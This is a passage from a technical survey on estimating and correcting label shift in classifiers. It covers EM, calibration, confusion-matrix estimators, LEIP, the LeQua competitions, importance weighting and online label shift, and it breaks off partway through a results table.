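The E-step applies the Bayes correction for a known prior, using the current estimate in place of the known value. The M-step updates that estimate by counting patients in fractions, so someone with a 70% probability of disease adds 0.7 to the sick and 0.3 to the healthy. No iteration can lower the likelihood. The classifier needs no retraining, and when the estimate converges, the E-step has already computed the corrected probabilities for every patient.

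Suppose the 90/90 classifier, trained at 10% prevalence, flags 30% of the target's patients. Its source probability of disease is 50% for a flagged patient and 1.2% for anyone else. In the two-class form in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), the E-step turns a source probability r into

(r θ/ω) / [ r θ/ω + (1 − r)(1 − θ)/(1 − ω) ]

where ω is the source prevalence and θ is the current estimate. The M-step then adds 30% of the figure for flagged patients to 70% of the figure for the others.

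| Round | Estimate at start | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.629 | 0.021 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.696 | 0.028 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.727 | 0.032 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.740 | 0.034 | 0.246 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.036 | 0.250 |

The limit is 25%, the same as the confusion-matrix estimate. This classifier has only two outputs, so the target data reduce to one number, the flagged share. Both methods give the prevalence π at which the expected flagged share, 0.1 + 0.8π, equals the observed 0.3.

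The two methods give different answers when no possible prevalence fits the data, as with the 8% flagged share, for which the confusion matrix gave −2.5%. EM averages probabilities, which cannot be negative, so its estimate falls towards zero instead. That estimate is more usable, but it lacks the warning that an impossible figure provides.

EM can also be very slow. In the example above, each round removes more than half of the remaining error by the end, but progress is much slower with the poor classifier from the previous section, which has a 60% hit rate and a 50% false-alarm rate. When prevalence is 25%, it flags 52.5% of patients. Starting from 10%, the first round of EM moves the estimate only to 10.05%, and it takes more than 400 rounds to get within one point of 25%. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than a tenth of a point would stop after the first round and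 report almost no shift. Since ℓ is concave, a standard convex optimiser will find the same maximum.

### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The formulas use p_s(y|x), the true probability of each class given x at the source. In practice, developers substitute the classifier's output. Methods based on the confusion matrix correct for the classifier's measured errors, but EM assumes its probabilities are correct.

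Overconfidence can make EM find a shift when there is none. In the earlier example, the classifier gives flagged patients a 90% probability of being sick, but only half of them are sick at the source. If everyone else still gets 1.2% and 18% of patients are flagged, as at the source, EM starts from the source prevalence of 10% and settles on 19%.

To prevent this, Alexandari and colleagues recommend using the classifier's average prediction on source data as the source prior, even where the true class shares are known. They showed that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns the prior it started from if and only if that prior equals this average. Here the average is 17.2%. Dividing EM's result by 17.2% gives the importance weight for disease, and multiplying that weight by the true source prevalence gives the estimates in the last column.

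| True prevalence at the target | Flagged | EM, source prior from labels | EM, source prior from average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shift) | 18% | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 30% | 32.9% | 17.6% |

So using the average prediction removes the false alarm but leaves a large error when the prevalence has changed, and neither choice makes up for inaccurate probabilities.

In real data the choice can matter far more. Alexandari and colleagues tested both options on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, changing the share of healthy eyes from 73% in the source data to 50%. After temperature scaling, EM raised accuracy by about 2 points when the source prior came from average predictions, but lowered it by about 65 points when the prior came from labels. Zhang found the reverse on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, where counting labels gave EM a lower error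 when the classifier was uncalibrated or had only temperature scaling.

Some models have no source prior because they were not trained on the task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tried EM on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over whatever options a user supplies, and used its average prediction as the source prior. Under simulated shift, EM lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 points on the two datasets where that error was largest, and had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibration with labelled data helped much more. Iqbal and colleagues point out that a correct average does not make the individual probabilities correct, so EM need not converge to the true prior for such a model. EM also cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, because the E-step only multiplies the model's probabilities.

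Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, worked out the size of the error in a simple case. Inputs are single numbers. Class 0 follows a bell curve centred on μ and class 1 a bell curve centred on −μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally common at the source, and class 0 has share α at the target. The classifier checks only the sign of x. It gives class 0 a probability of c when x is positive or zero, and 1 − c when x is negative. Let q be the true share of class 0 among source inputs with x ≥ 0. With unlimited target data, the errors in the two importance weights add up to

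4 | (1 − 2α)(q − c) / (1 − 2c) |

The error is zero if c = q, that is, if the classifier is calibrated. Otherwise, it is proportional to the size of the shift and to the calibration error, and more target data does not reduce it. For μ = 1, q is 84%. If the true share of class 0 at the target is 90%, an overconfident classifier with c = 95% gives an estimate of 80%. An underconfident one with c = 75% would give 105%, which the method has to cut to 100%.

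The classifier in this example is calibrated but crude. It gives x = 0.1 and x = 3 the same 84% probability, although x = 3 is almost certainly class 0. MLLS still finds the right prior, because calibration requires only that each predicted probability be correct on average over the inputs that receive it.

### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

The repair is to recalibrate the classifier on labelled source data that it did not train on. Let z_j be its raw score for class j. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) computes

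q_j = exp(z_j/T + b_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i/T + b_i)

The temperature T is shared by all classes, and each class j has its own constant b_j. A developer chooses the values of T and b_j that maximize the probability of the held-out labels. With two classes, this is Platt scaling, a much older method. Setting every b_j to zero gives ordinary temperature scaling.

The constants are needed because temperature scaling can only move all predictions towards equal probabilities or away from them. Correcting an overconfident network means moving its predictions towards equal probabilities, which tends to raise the average probability of rare classes above their true share. In the overconfident example, T = 1.5 together with a constant of −1.46 for disease restores the correct 50% and 1.2%, while no finite temperature alone can turn 90% into 50%.

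BCTS also makes both ways of setting the source prior give the same number, because at the best-fitting constants the average prediction for each class on the calibration data equals that class's share of the labels. In the retina experiment by Alexandari and colleagues, EM after BCTS raised accuracy by 3.8 points with either choice.

Developers often judge calibration by expected calibration error, which compares the probability of the top class with how often that class is right. Alexandari and colleagues found this a poor guide for label shift, where the probabilities of the other classes also matter. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 calibration examples, they compared temperature scaling with vector scaling, which multiplies each class's score by a separate number. Vector scaling had a higher calibration error (1.18% against 1.07%) but gave the held-out labels a higher probability, and that probability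 better predicted how much EM would improve accuracy.

### One account of both estimators

Garg and colleagues showed that the confusion-matrix and maximum-likelihood estimators are two versions of one procedure. Let z be anything computed from the input x alone. Under label shift, the distribution of z within a class is the same at both sites, so for every value of z

p_t(z) = Σ_y p_s(z, y) w(y)

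The left side comes from unlabelled target data and p_s(z, y) from labelled source data, so the task is to find weights that make the two sides match. A developer has to choose what to use as z and how to do the matching.

In BBSE, the confusion-matrix estimator, z is the predicted label, so there is one equation for each class, and solving them gives the weights. In MLLS, z is the classifier's full list of probabilities, which can take infinitely many values, so there are too many equations to solve one by one. MLLS instead picks the weights that bring the right side as close as possible to the left in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the average of log Σ_y p_s(y|z) w(y) over the target. If the classifier is calibrated, p_s(y|z) is its stated probability for class y, and the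 average becomes the log-likelihood ℓ, averaged over patients.

The confusion matrix can also be used for calibration. This method gives each patient, as class probabilities, the class proportions among source patients with the same predicted label. The probabilities are always calibrated on the data used to compute them, however bad the original classifier, but they are coarse because everyone with the same label gets the same probabilities. The 50% and 1.2% in the worked example are probabilities of this kind.

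To find out why maximum likelihood label shift (MLLS) usually does better than black box shift estimation (BBSE), Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on probabilities taken from the confusion matrix, using simulated data and two image datasets. This version performed about as well as BBSE, and both did worse than maximum likelihood on probabilities calibrated by bias-corrected temperature scaling. So the advantage of MLLS comes from its finer probabilities, and it matters little whether a method solves equations or maximises a likelihood.

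The loss from coarse probabilities can be large. Suppose the poor classifier's flags came in two strengths:

| Output | Sick patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 20% | 2% |
| Weak flag | 40% | 48% |
| No flag | 40% | 50% |

The hit rate is still 60% and the false-alarm rate is still 50%. With 1,000 target patients and a prevalence of 25%, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 15.8 points if the estimator treats all flags the same. If it distinguishes the two strengths of flag, the standard error drops to 4.3 points, assuming that the rates in the table are known exactly. An estimator that treats all flags the same would need about 13 times as many patients to match that.

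Garg and colleagues also found, in their two-class simulation, that the error shrank as they grouped the true probabilities into more bins. They note that this may not hold when the probabilities come from a limited labelled sample, because finer bins hold fewer examples each and calibration gets worse.

### When the estimate converges, and what error remains

Garg and colleagues prove that the MLLS estimate converges to the true weights as the target sample grows, assuming label shift, a source that contains every class, and two further conditions.

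The classifier must be *canonically calibrated*, meaning that among source inputs that receive a particular list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as the list states. Calibrating each class separately is not enough. Garg and colleagues built an example with six possible inputs and three classes in which every class is calibrated separately. Two of the inputs, for instance, both get 10% for class 1, while the true probabilities of that class are 20% and 0%, which average to 10%. When the true target prior is 80%, 10% and 10%, MLLS converges to about 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%.

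Different class priors must also produce different distributions of classifier outputs. For a calibrated classifier, this holds exactly when the soft-output confusion matrix is invertible. BBSE with soft outputs requires the same condition, so switching to maximum likelihood does not help when the classifier cannot separate two classes.

These conditions are sufficient. Calibration is also necessary in the two-Gaussian example, but Garg and colleagues do not claim that it is always necessary.

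For a classifier that is only roughly calibrated, they bound the error as follows, leaving out constants in the first term and minor differences between the two σ's:

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ) × 1/√m + (C/σ) × E

The number σ measures how sharply the likelihood curves in its flattest direction. A coarse or weak classifier makes the likelihood flat and σ small, which increases both terms.

The term with 1/√m is the *finite-sample error*, which shrinks with more unlabelled target inputs. The other term is the *miscalibration error*, which more target data does not reduce. E is the typical distance, on source data, between the classifier's probabilities and the true class frequencies among inputs given those probabilities. In the proof, C grows with the largest importance weight, so a calibration error that has little effect under a mild shift can have a large one if a disease becomes fifty times more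 common.

E combines an error of order 1/√n from recalibrating on n labelled source examples with the error that remains at the best possible setting of the calibration method. If BCTS can represent the true correction, the second error is zero and the total error shrinks at the same rate as BBSE's. Otherwise, the estimate stays wrong even with unlimited data from both sites.

Fine-grained probabilities give a larger σ than the confusion matrix but are harder to calibrate. This suggests that BBSE is the safer choice when the network is uncalibrated or there are too few labelled examples to fit the calibration constants. Alexandari and colleagues found that BBSE and RLLS tended to beat EM without calibration, but that EM tended to do better once the calibration included a constant for each class.

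Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, considers a target that does not fit the label-shift model because a small share of inputs comes from none of the known classes, such as patients with a new disease. He proves that the error this adds to the maximum-likelihood estimate depends only on the size of that share, not on what those inputs look like. His bounds hold for finite samples and also cover scattered outliers.

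Broader violations of the label shift assumption are harder to notice. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends the EM iteration from a fixed list of classes to general labels, which could include a continuous score. If the iteration converges to positive weights, one can describe the target as a label shift with those weights, followed by a covariate shift that accounts for any remaining difference in the inputs and leaves the corrected probabilities unchanged. EM can therefore converge smoothly to a plausible prior even when p(x|y) has changed, so convergence is not evidence that the label shift assumption holds.

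### LEIP: counting labels in order of confidence

Zhang's method, published in April 2026 under the name LEIP, uses the same Bayes correction as EM but applies it to one input at a time. It has four steps:

1. Find the classifier's lowest recall on labelled source data. Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier labels correctly. If the lowest is 85%, set aside the 85% of target inputs on which the classifier is most confident.
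2. Count the predicted labels in this confident group. The shares are the starting estimate of the prior.
3. Go through the remaining inputs from most to least confident. Correct each one's probabilities with the current estimate, add its most probable label to the count, and update the estimate before moving to the next.
4. Use the final estimate to correct every target input again, including the confident ones. The shares of the resulting labels are the answer.

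EM repeatedly averages the probabilities of the whole sample, so its estimate depends on all of them. LEIP counts only the top label and makes a fixed number of passes through the data. Zhang argues that LEIP therefore needs a weaker form of calibration, in which the most probable class after the correction has to be the right one but the exact percentages can be off. Zhang concedes that guaranteeing this for every possible new prior would require complete calibration. In simulations, LEIP had lower errors than EM after bias-corrected calibration.

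The method relies on the confident group containing almost no mistakes. Zhang justifies the cut-off by arguing that accuracy on any mix of classes is at least the lowest recall, so at most 15% of inputs can be misclassified in this example. But leaving out the least confident 15% removes all the mistakes only if they are all in that 15%.

Zhang gives no proof that LEIP converges to the true prior, and in some simple cases it does not. If the 90/90 classifier is trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, its confidence is 90% for everyone, flagged or not, so all target patients fall into the confident group. If 30% of them are flagged, LEIP takes that raw share as the prevalence, and the final correction changes nobody's label. EM would give the true figure, 25%, because the classifier is perfectly calibrated. LEIP's error shrinks as the classifier becomes more accurate, which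 may be why it does not show in tests on easy images.

The algorithm as published can also miss rare classes. If no patient in the confident group has a particular disease as the top label, that disease's starting share is zero. Every later correction multiplies this share, so it stays at zero however many patients have the disease. EM avoids this by starting from the source prior, which gives every class a positive share.

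## Experiments with simulated label shift

At most real sites, nobody knows the true class proportions, so nobody can measure an estimate's error. Researchers therefore simulate the shift. They draw source and target samples with different class proportions from a fully labeled dataset, hide the target labels from the estimator, and compare its estimate with the proportions they chose.

### Three ways to make a shift

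Lipton and colleagues used three procedures, and later researchers have borrowed from them:

- *Knock-out shift* removes a fraction of one class from the source. Removing half of the fives from a balanced set of ten handwritten digits cuts their share from 10% to 5.3%. If the target stays balanced, fives have an importance weight of 1.9.
- *Tweak-one shift* gives one class a chosen share and divides the rest equally among the others. If the source is balanced and one digit makes up half of the target, its weight is 5 and every other digit's is 0.56.
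- *Dirichlet shift* draws the whole list of class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a parameter α. At α = 1 every possible mix is equally likely. Smaller values concentrate the target in a few classes, and larger ones keep it close to balanced.

Zhang gives sample draws for ten classes. At α = 0.1, four classes make up 99% of the target and three have shares that round to zero. At α = 1, the largest class has 46% and the smallest 0.2%. At α = 10, all the shares lie between 6% and 13%.

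Researchers disagree about whether the same image may appear in the target more than once. Garg and colleagues drew 5,000 target images with replacement from the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images per class. If one class makes up 44% of the target, 2,200 images must come from a pool of 1,000, so each image in that class appears more than twice on average. Zhang considers such samples unrealistic and draws without replacement, which limits the size of the target. With 3,000 test images per class and one class at 44%, the target can hold at most about 6,800 images.

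### Estimation error on images

Lipton and colleagues first tested BBSE, their confusion-matrix estimator, on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a two-layer network on half of the labelled data, measured the confusion matrix on the other half, and drew targets with α set to 0.1, 1 and 10. They compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, an older method that chooses class weights to make the source inputs as a whole resemble the target inputs. This method inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every example, so doubling the data takes about eight times as much computation, and they could run it on at most 8,000 examples. BBSE's error fell faster than kernel mean matching's as the data grew. BBSE did worse only on extremely small datasets, where using half of the labels to train the classifier reduces its accuracy most.

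The CIFAR-10 experiments compared the corrected classifier only with the uncorrected one, because the kernel method could not be run on that dataset. They varied one class's share from 0 to 100% and α from 1,000 down to 0.001, and the correction improved accuracy.

Garg and colleagues compared the confusion-matrix and maximum-likelihood estimators on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and on a simulated mixture of two bell curves. They used a balanced source and 100 random target sets for each setting. Maximum likelihood with bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) estimated the weights with a lower squared error than BBSE or its regularised version, RLLS, at every shift and sample size. Its error was 2 to 10 times lower, with the widest gap under severe shift. In the two-curve simulation, the estimator had the exact source probabilities, which are unknown in practice, so the image results are a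 more useful guide.

Zhang's 2026 experiments show how much the gap depends on calibration. Zhang trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, used 2,500 labelled images to calibrate it and measure the confusion matrix, and drew 50 targets for each α. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights, in thousandths. EM is the maximum-likelihood estimator, and LEIP is Zhang's own method. Vector scaling here includes a constant for each class, as BCTS does.

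| Estimator | Calibration | α = 0.1 (severe) | α = 1 | α = 10 (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | none | 50.1 | 9.23 | 1.30 |
| RLLS | none | 5.27 | 2.55 | 1.62 |
| EM | none | 14.06 | 3.37 | 1.45 |
| LEIP | none | 12.62 | 2.83 | 1.08 |
| RLLS | BCTS | 4.66 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| EM | BCTS | 3.16 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| LEIP | BCTS | 2.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| RLLS | vector scaling | 4.07 | 2.17 | 1.26 |
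| EM | vector scaling | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| LEIP | vector scaling | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

A mean squared error of 0.05 means a typical weight is off by about 0.22, which is 2.2 percentage points of class share in a balanced ten-class source. EM with vector scaling reduces the class-share error to 0.3 percentage points.

Under severe shift, RLLS, which uses the confusion matrix, has lower error than EM on the uncalibrated network, but EM has lower error after calibration. The error of RLLS is about 4.6 times that of EM with vector scaling but only 1.5 times with BCTS, and the two errors are equal with BCTS and 4,000 validation images. The results in the table use a source prior estimated from the network's average prediction. When the prior is counted from the labels instead, EM and LEIP beat RLLS even on uncalibrated networks.

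With BCTS or vector scaling, LEIP had a lower error than EM in all 36 comparisons on the two datasets. Without those calibrations, it sometimes had a higher error than EM on MNIST.

In the mild-shift column (α = 10), counting the predicted labels had an error of 1.41 with only 1,000 validation images, and every correction had a higher error, from 2.12 to 4.57. On MNIST, counting also had the lowest error at α = 10 with 500 or 1,500 validation images. When class shares have barely changed, there is little bias to remove, and a correction mostly adds sampling error from the validation set.

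### Other data and other estimators

The ranking of the methods is less settled for data other than images. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) split its multiclass tests by whether the absolute changes in class shares summed to more or less than 0.5. The methods that did best overall also held up best under the larger shifts, and a confusion-matrix estimator built on averaged probabilities was almost unaffected.

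Another variant, proposed by Jerome Friedman, changes the cut-off before counting. It flags an input as a member of a class if the predicted probability of that class exceeds the class's share in the source. If 10% of source patients have a disease, it flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. When the probabilities are accurate, this cut-off maximizes the denominator of the two-class correction, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Dirk Tasche, in the *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (Bunse, González and colleagues, editors, 2024), notes that Friedman's method seems to do better than EM on many real-world datasets. He finds this surprising because both methods need estimates of the same probabilities.

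### The LeQua competitions

LeQua is a competition in estimating class shares, held in 2022 and 2024. *A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. The data are Amazon product reviews, labelled positive or negative in the two-class tasks and by product category in the multiclass tasks, which have 28 classes. Entrants had 5,000 labelled reviews for the two-class tasks and 20,000 for the multiclass tasks. The organisers scored their estimates on 5,000 target samples of 250 or 1,000 reviews. They drew each sample's class mix with every possible mix equally likely, which is Dirichlet shift at α = 1.

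The organisers ranked entries by relative error, which is the error in each class's share divided by its true share, averaged over classes. This measure weights rare classes heavily. The organisers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so if a sample of 250 reviews contains no negative ones and the estimate is 1%, the relative error for that class is about 5. The table shows the tasks in which entrants received each review as a ready-made list of numbers, with the average absolute error in percentage points in brackets.

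| | Two classes, 2022 | 28 classes, 2022 | Two classes, 2024 | 28 classes, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.109 (2.4) | 0.880 (1.2) | 0.098 (2.1) | 0.922 (2.1) |
| EM | 0.114 (2.5) | 1.182 (2.0) | 0.111 (2.1) | 1.162 (1.3) |
| Confusion matrix, averaged probabilities | 0.152 (3.0) | 1.305 (1.6) | 0.134 (2.4) | 1.194 (1.6) |
| Counting predicted labels | 1.084 (9.2) | 1.894 (1.4) | 0.977 (8.0) | 2.310 (1.7) |
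| Assuming the source shares | 3.267 (32.3) | 4.577 (4.2) | not run | not run |

The 2022 winners in these tasks, teams from KU Leuven (two classes) and Dortmund (28 classes), both used carefully tuned versions of EM. The Dortmund team had planned to add a smoothing step, but tuning nearly switched it off, and they found that the settings of the underlying classifier mattered more. In two other tasks, entrants received the raw text. QuaNet, a neural network entered by the organisers as a baseline, did best on two classes with a relative error of 0.078, and a team from the University of Oviedo won on 28 classes with 1.231. Plain EM ranked between second and fifth in all four 2022 tasks.

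In 2024 a team from the University of New South Wales won the two-class task by taking the median estimate from several classifiers. Its lead over EM was not statistically significant, and the organisers call two-class estimation almost a solved problem.

Estimating class proportions is far from solved with 28 classes. The average class has a share of 3.6%, so even the 2022 winner's error of 1.2 percentage points is a third of the average share. The ranking of methods also depends on the error measure. In 2022, counting predicted labels had a smaller absolute error than EM but a much larger relative error. In 2024, the Oviedo team won on relative error, which it had trained its network to minimise, but its absolute error was larger than that of counting predicted labels.

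The organisers also gave entrants 1,000 development samples with known class shares, drawn in the same way as the test samples. A hospital would not have such samples. Most teams used them to choose settings, and the Oviedo team trained on them directly, so the winning figures are optimistic for anyone with a single labelled source.

In the same proceedings, Kevin Kloos, who entered the 2024 two-class task for Leiden University, reports training 100 support vector machine classifiers with different settings, of which 76 converged. With the best settings, EM had the lowest error of four methods, at 2.05 points, against 2.23 to 2.67 for the others. But EM was more sensitive to the choice of classifier. Its error stayed below 5 points for only 22 of the 76, compared with 44 to 47 for each of the other methods. This fits the theory, in which EM depends on accurate probabilities.

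### Rescaling the outputs or retraining

A good estimate of the class shares improves diagnosis only when it is used to correct the classifier. There are two ways to do this. *Rescaling* multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the estimated weights, as in the Bayes correction for a known prior, and needs no new training. *Retraining* fits a new classifier to the source data, with each example counted in proportion to its weight.

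When Zhang rescaled the outputs with estimated weights, accuracy rose slightly at α = 0.1 but did not change significantly for larger α. Average recall across classes fell sharply at α = 0.1. Zhang concludes that existing corrections do not reliably improve a classifier. But the formula should lower recall in this way, because when a class is rare at the target, the correction assigns doubtful cases to more common classes. This raises overall accuracy but lowers recall for the rare class. A site that cares most about rare classes can keep the corrected probabilities and lower the cut-off for those classes.

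Rescaling improved accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, probably mostly because a good network finds few of its images ambiguous. It helped more on the retinal photographs, whose grades are harder to tell apart.

Lipton and colleagues preferred retraining. Their algorithm first estimates the weights with BBSE, with the safeguards already described for near-singular matrices and negative weights. It then trains a new classifier on the half of the source data that trained the first one, minimising the weighted loss

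Σ_i w(y_i) ℓ(x_i, y_i)

Here ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. The weighting works on paper because the average weighted loss over the source is

Σ_y ∫ p_s(y) p(x|y) × [p_t(y)/p_s(y)] × ℓ(x, y) dx = Σ_y ∫ p_t(y) p(x|y) ℓ(x, y) dx

The right-hand side is the average loss at the target, so minimising the weighted loss should give the classifier that is best there.

### Why the weights wear off

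Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weighting often fails in large networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with class weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, where each model's label was the majority vote of nine training runs. Among models that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed.

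Byrd and Lipton also simulated correcting label shift on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Weighting helped at first, but the benefit shrank as training went on. Lipton and colleagues' earlier results may therefore partly reflect short training. They trained for 10 passes on CIFAR-10, while Byrd and Lipton found that some networks need up to 200 before their test accuracy settles.

Weighting loses its effect over long training because of the shape of the loss. An example's margin, m, is its distance on the correct side of the decision boundary. For large margins, the usual cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m). A weight of 50 makes this 50e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 3.9)), as if the example were 3.9 units closer to the boundary. But once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger. The margins then grow without limit, and a shift of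 3.9 becomes negligible.

Earlier theory had shown that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, continued training moves a linear classifier toward the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Weighting an example by 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies do not move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained the fading effect of weighting and extended the explanation to non-linear networks. A 2025 replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, again found that weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded.

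Cats and dogs are distinct, so the right answer for each picture does not depend on how common dogs are, and the weights arguably should have no effect here. To test whether ambiguous classes would change this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the flipped labels and so fit every training example.

Several changes to training bring some of the effect back:

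- A penalty on large network parameters, known as L2 regularisation, stops the margins from growing. How much the class weights matter then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the shift.
- Stopping early works too, with the same difficulty of choosing when. It may happen by default: developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for 3 or 4 passes, and in Byrd and Lipton's test the most extreme weights took over 100 to settle.
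- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved an effect for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not pin down. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.
- Removing examples of the class that is too common clearly changed the predictions, but it throws away data.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls as 1/m^a, where m is the margin and a is positive. A weight w then has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/a), a proportional change that does not fade as margins grow. In their theoretical example, the training classes are unbalanced, the test classes are balanced, and the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples. The widest-gap boundary then misclassifies at least one test case in eight,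 however the developer weights the examples, while the error of the new loss shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

Achieving this requires different weights from those the estimators produce. If one class outnumbers the other ten to one, the importance weight is 10, but the theorem for a = 1 requires about its cube, 1,000. Cubing also magnifies errors, so a weight 20% too high becomes 73% too high. In Wang and colleagues' neural network experiments, which included an unbalanced two-class version of CIFAR-10, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy.

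For a large network, rescaling the predicted probabilities is the better default. It happens after training, so its effect cannot fade during training, and a new estimate of the class shares requires only a new multiplication. Rescaling needs calibrated probabilities, but estimating the class shares often needs them too. Retraining with weights makes more sense for a simple model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, because the model cannot fit well everywhere and the weights determine where its errors fall.

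### What resampling guarantees

Simulated label shift experiments measure estimation error well because the true class proportions are known exactly, and researchers can draw a hundred target samples and change one factor at a time. Garg and colleagues could trace maximum likelihood's advantage to its use of finer-grained probabilities because they held everything else fixed.

Resampling guarantees the assumption that the estimators depend on, because all the images of a class come from one pool and p(x|y) is therefore the same in the source and the target, whatever proportions the researcher picks. An estimator that would fail if pneumonia looked slightly different at the second hospital can still score perfectly in such a test. A low error under Dirichlet shift is therefore evidence about sampling and calibration, but not about whether label shift describes a real pair of sites. The simulated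 shifts are also unusually large. In the 2022 two-class task, an entrant who assumed that nothing had changed would have been off by 32 points on average.

One task in LeQua 2024 used samples that the organisers had not rebalanced. Each sample held 200 reviews of a single product, and entrants had to estimate the shares of one-star to five-star ratings. Averaging the classifier's probabilities with no correction came third of eleven methods, EM came ninth, and the two confusion-matrix methods came last. The organisers attribute this ranking to smaller shifts in the class shares. Another possible cause is that p(x|y) also changed between samples, since reviews of one product may share vocabulary that other reviews with the same rating lack.

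## Class priors that change over time

The estimators described so far assume a single change, from one source to one target. But a hospital may use a classifier for years, and the class prior can keep changing during that time. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of MRI scans, whose mix changes between the skiing season and the rest of the year. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, describe a program that distinguishes flu from hay fever. Each illness has similar symptoms all year, but the season and any outbreaks determine which is more common.

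This problem is called *online label shift*. Unlabelled inputs arrive in rounds, and the class prior may differ in every round, but p(x|y) never changes. No labels arrive after training. From here on, the subscript t counts rounds, and q_t is the class prior in round t.

### Long and short windows

The two-class correction can be applied to a single patient. With the 90/90 test, a flagged patient gives an estimated prevalence of (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 112.5%, and an unflagged one gives (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −12.5%. Neither figure is possible, but the estimates average to the true prevalence over many patients. If prevalence is 25%, the test flags 30% of patients, and 0.3 × 112.5% − 0.7 × 12.5% = 25%. Each patient therefore gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 57 percentage points at this prevalence.

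The obvious remedy is to average over a window of recent patients. A long window gives a precise estimate of what the prior used to be, and a short window gives a noisy estimate of what it is now. Suppose prevalence rises steadily from 5% to 25% over 10,000 patients. At the end of the rise, the estimates look like this:

| Patients in the window | Standard error | Lag behind the true prevalence |
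|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 10.0 points |

The best window here is about 1,200 patients, but it would be about 300 if prevalence rose eight times as fast. Choosing the window therefore requires knowing how fast the prior is changing, which is unknown in advance.

### Updating the classifier without labels

Wu and colleagues were the first to treat this as a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a prediction, suffers a loss and adjusts itself, round after round. Normally the program sees the loss. Here it has to estimate it. Each round has three steps:

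1. **Estimate the prior.** Run the original classifier on the round's inputs and correct the predicted shares with the confusion matrix, as in BBSE. Call the result q̂_t.
2. **Estimate the loss.** Under label shift, the classifier's average loss on each class is the same in every round, so labelled source data can supply it. Write L_y(φ) for the average loss on class y of a classifier with parameters φ. The estimated loss in round t is Σ_y q̂_t(y) L_y(φ).
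3. **Update the classifier.** Move φ a small step in the direction that lowers the estimated loss: φ_{t+1} = φ_t − η × (gradient of the estimated loss at φ_t). The number η is the step size.

Suppose the loss is 0.6 on sick patients and 0.1 on healthy ones, and prevalence is 25%, so the true average loss is 0.225. A single flagged patient gives an estimate of 1.125 × 0.6 − 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.66, and an unflagged one gives 0.04. The average of these estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is also 0.225. The step size has the same trade-off as the window. Large steps make the classifier follow the newest patients, including their noise, while small steps make it adapt too slowly.

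In Wu and colleagues' version, φ consists of one weight per class, which multiplies the original classifier's probability for that class. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a stream of 100,000 images, one per round. The prior moved between a mix with 55% dogs and a mix with 55% cats, with every other class at 5%. They also used a real stream of 58,437 computer science papers, in the order they were submitted to the preprint server arXiv. A classifier trained on older papers had to sort them into 23 categories. The table shows the percentage of errors.

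| | Steady move from dogs to cats | Switch every 100 images | Switch every 1,000 | Switch every 10,000 | Real stream of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 | 27.21 |
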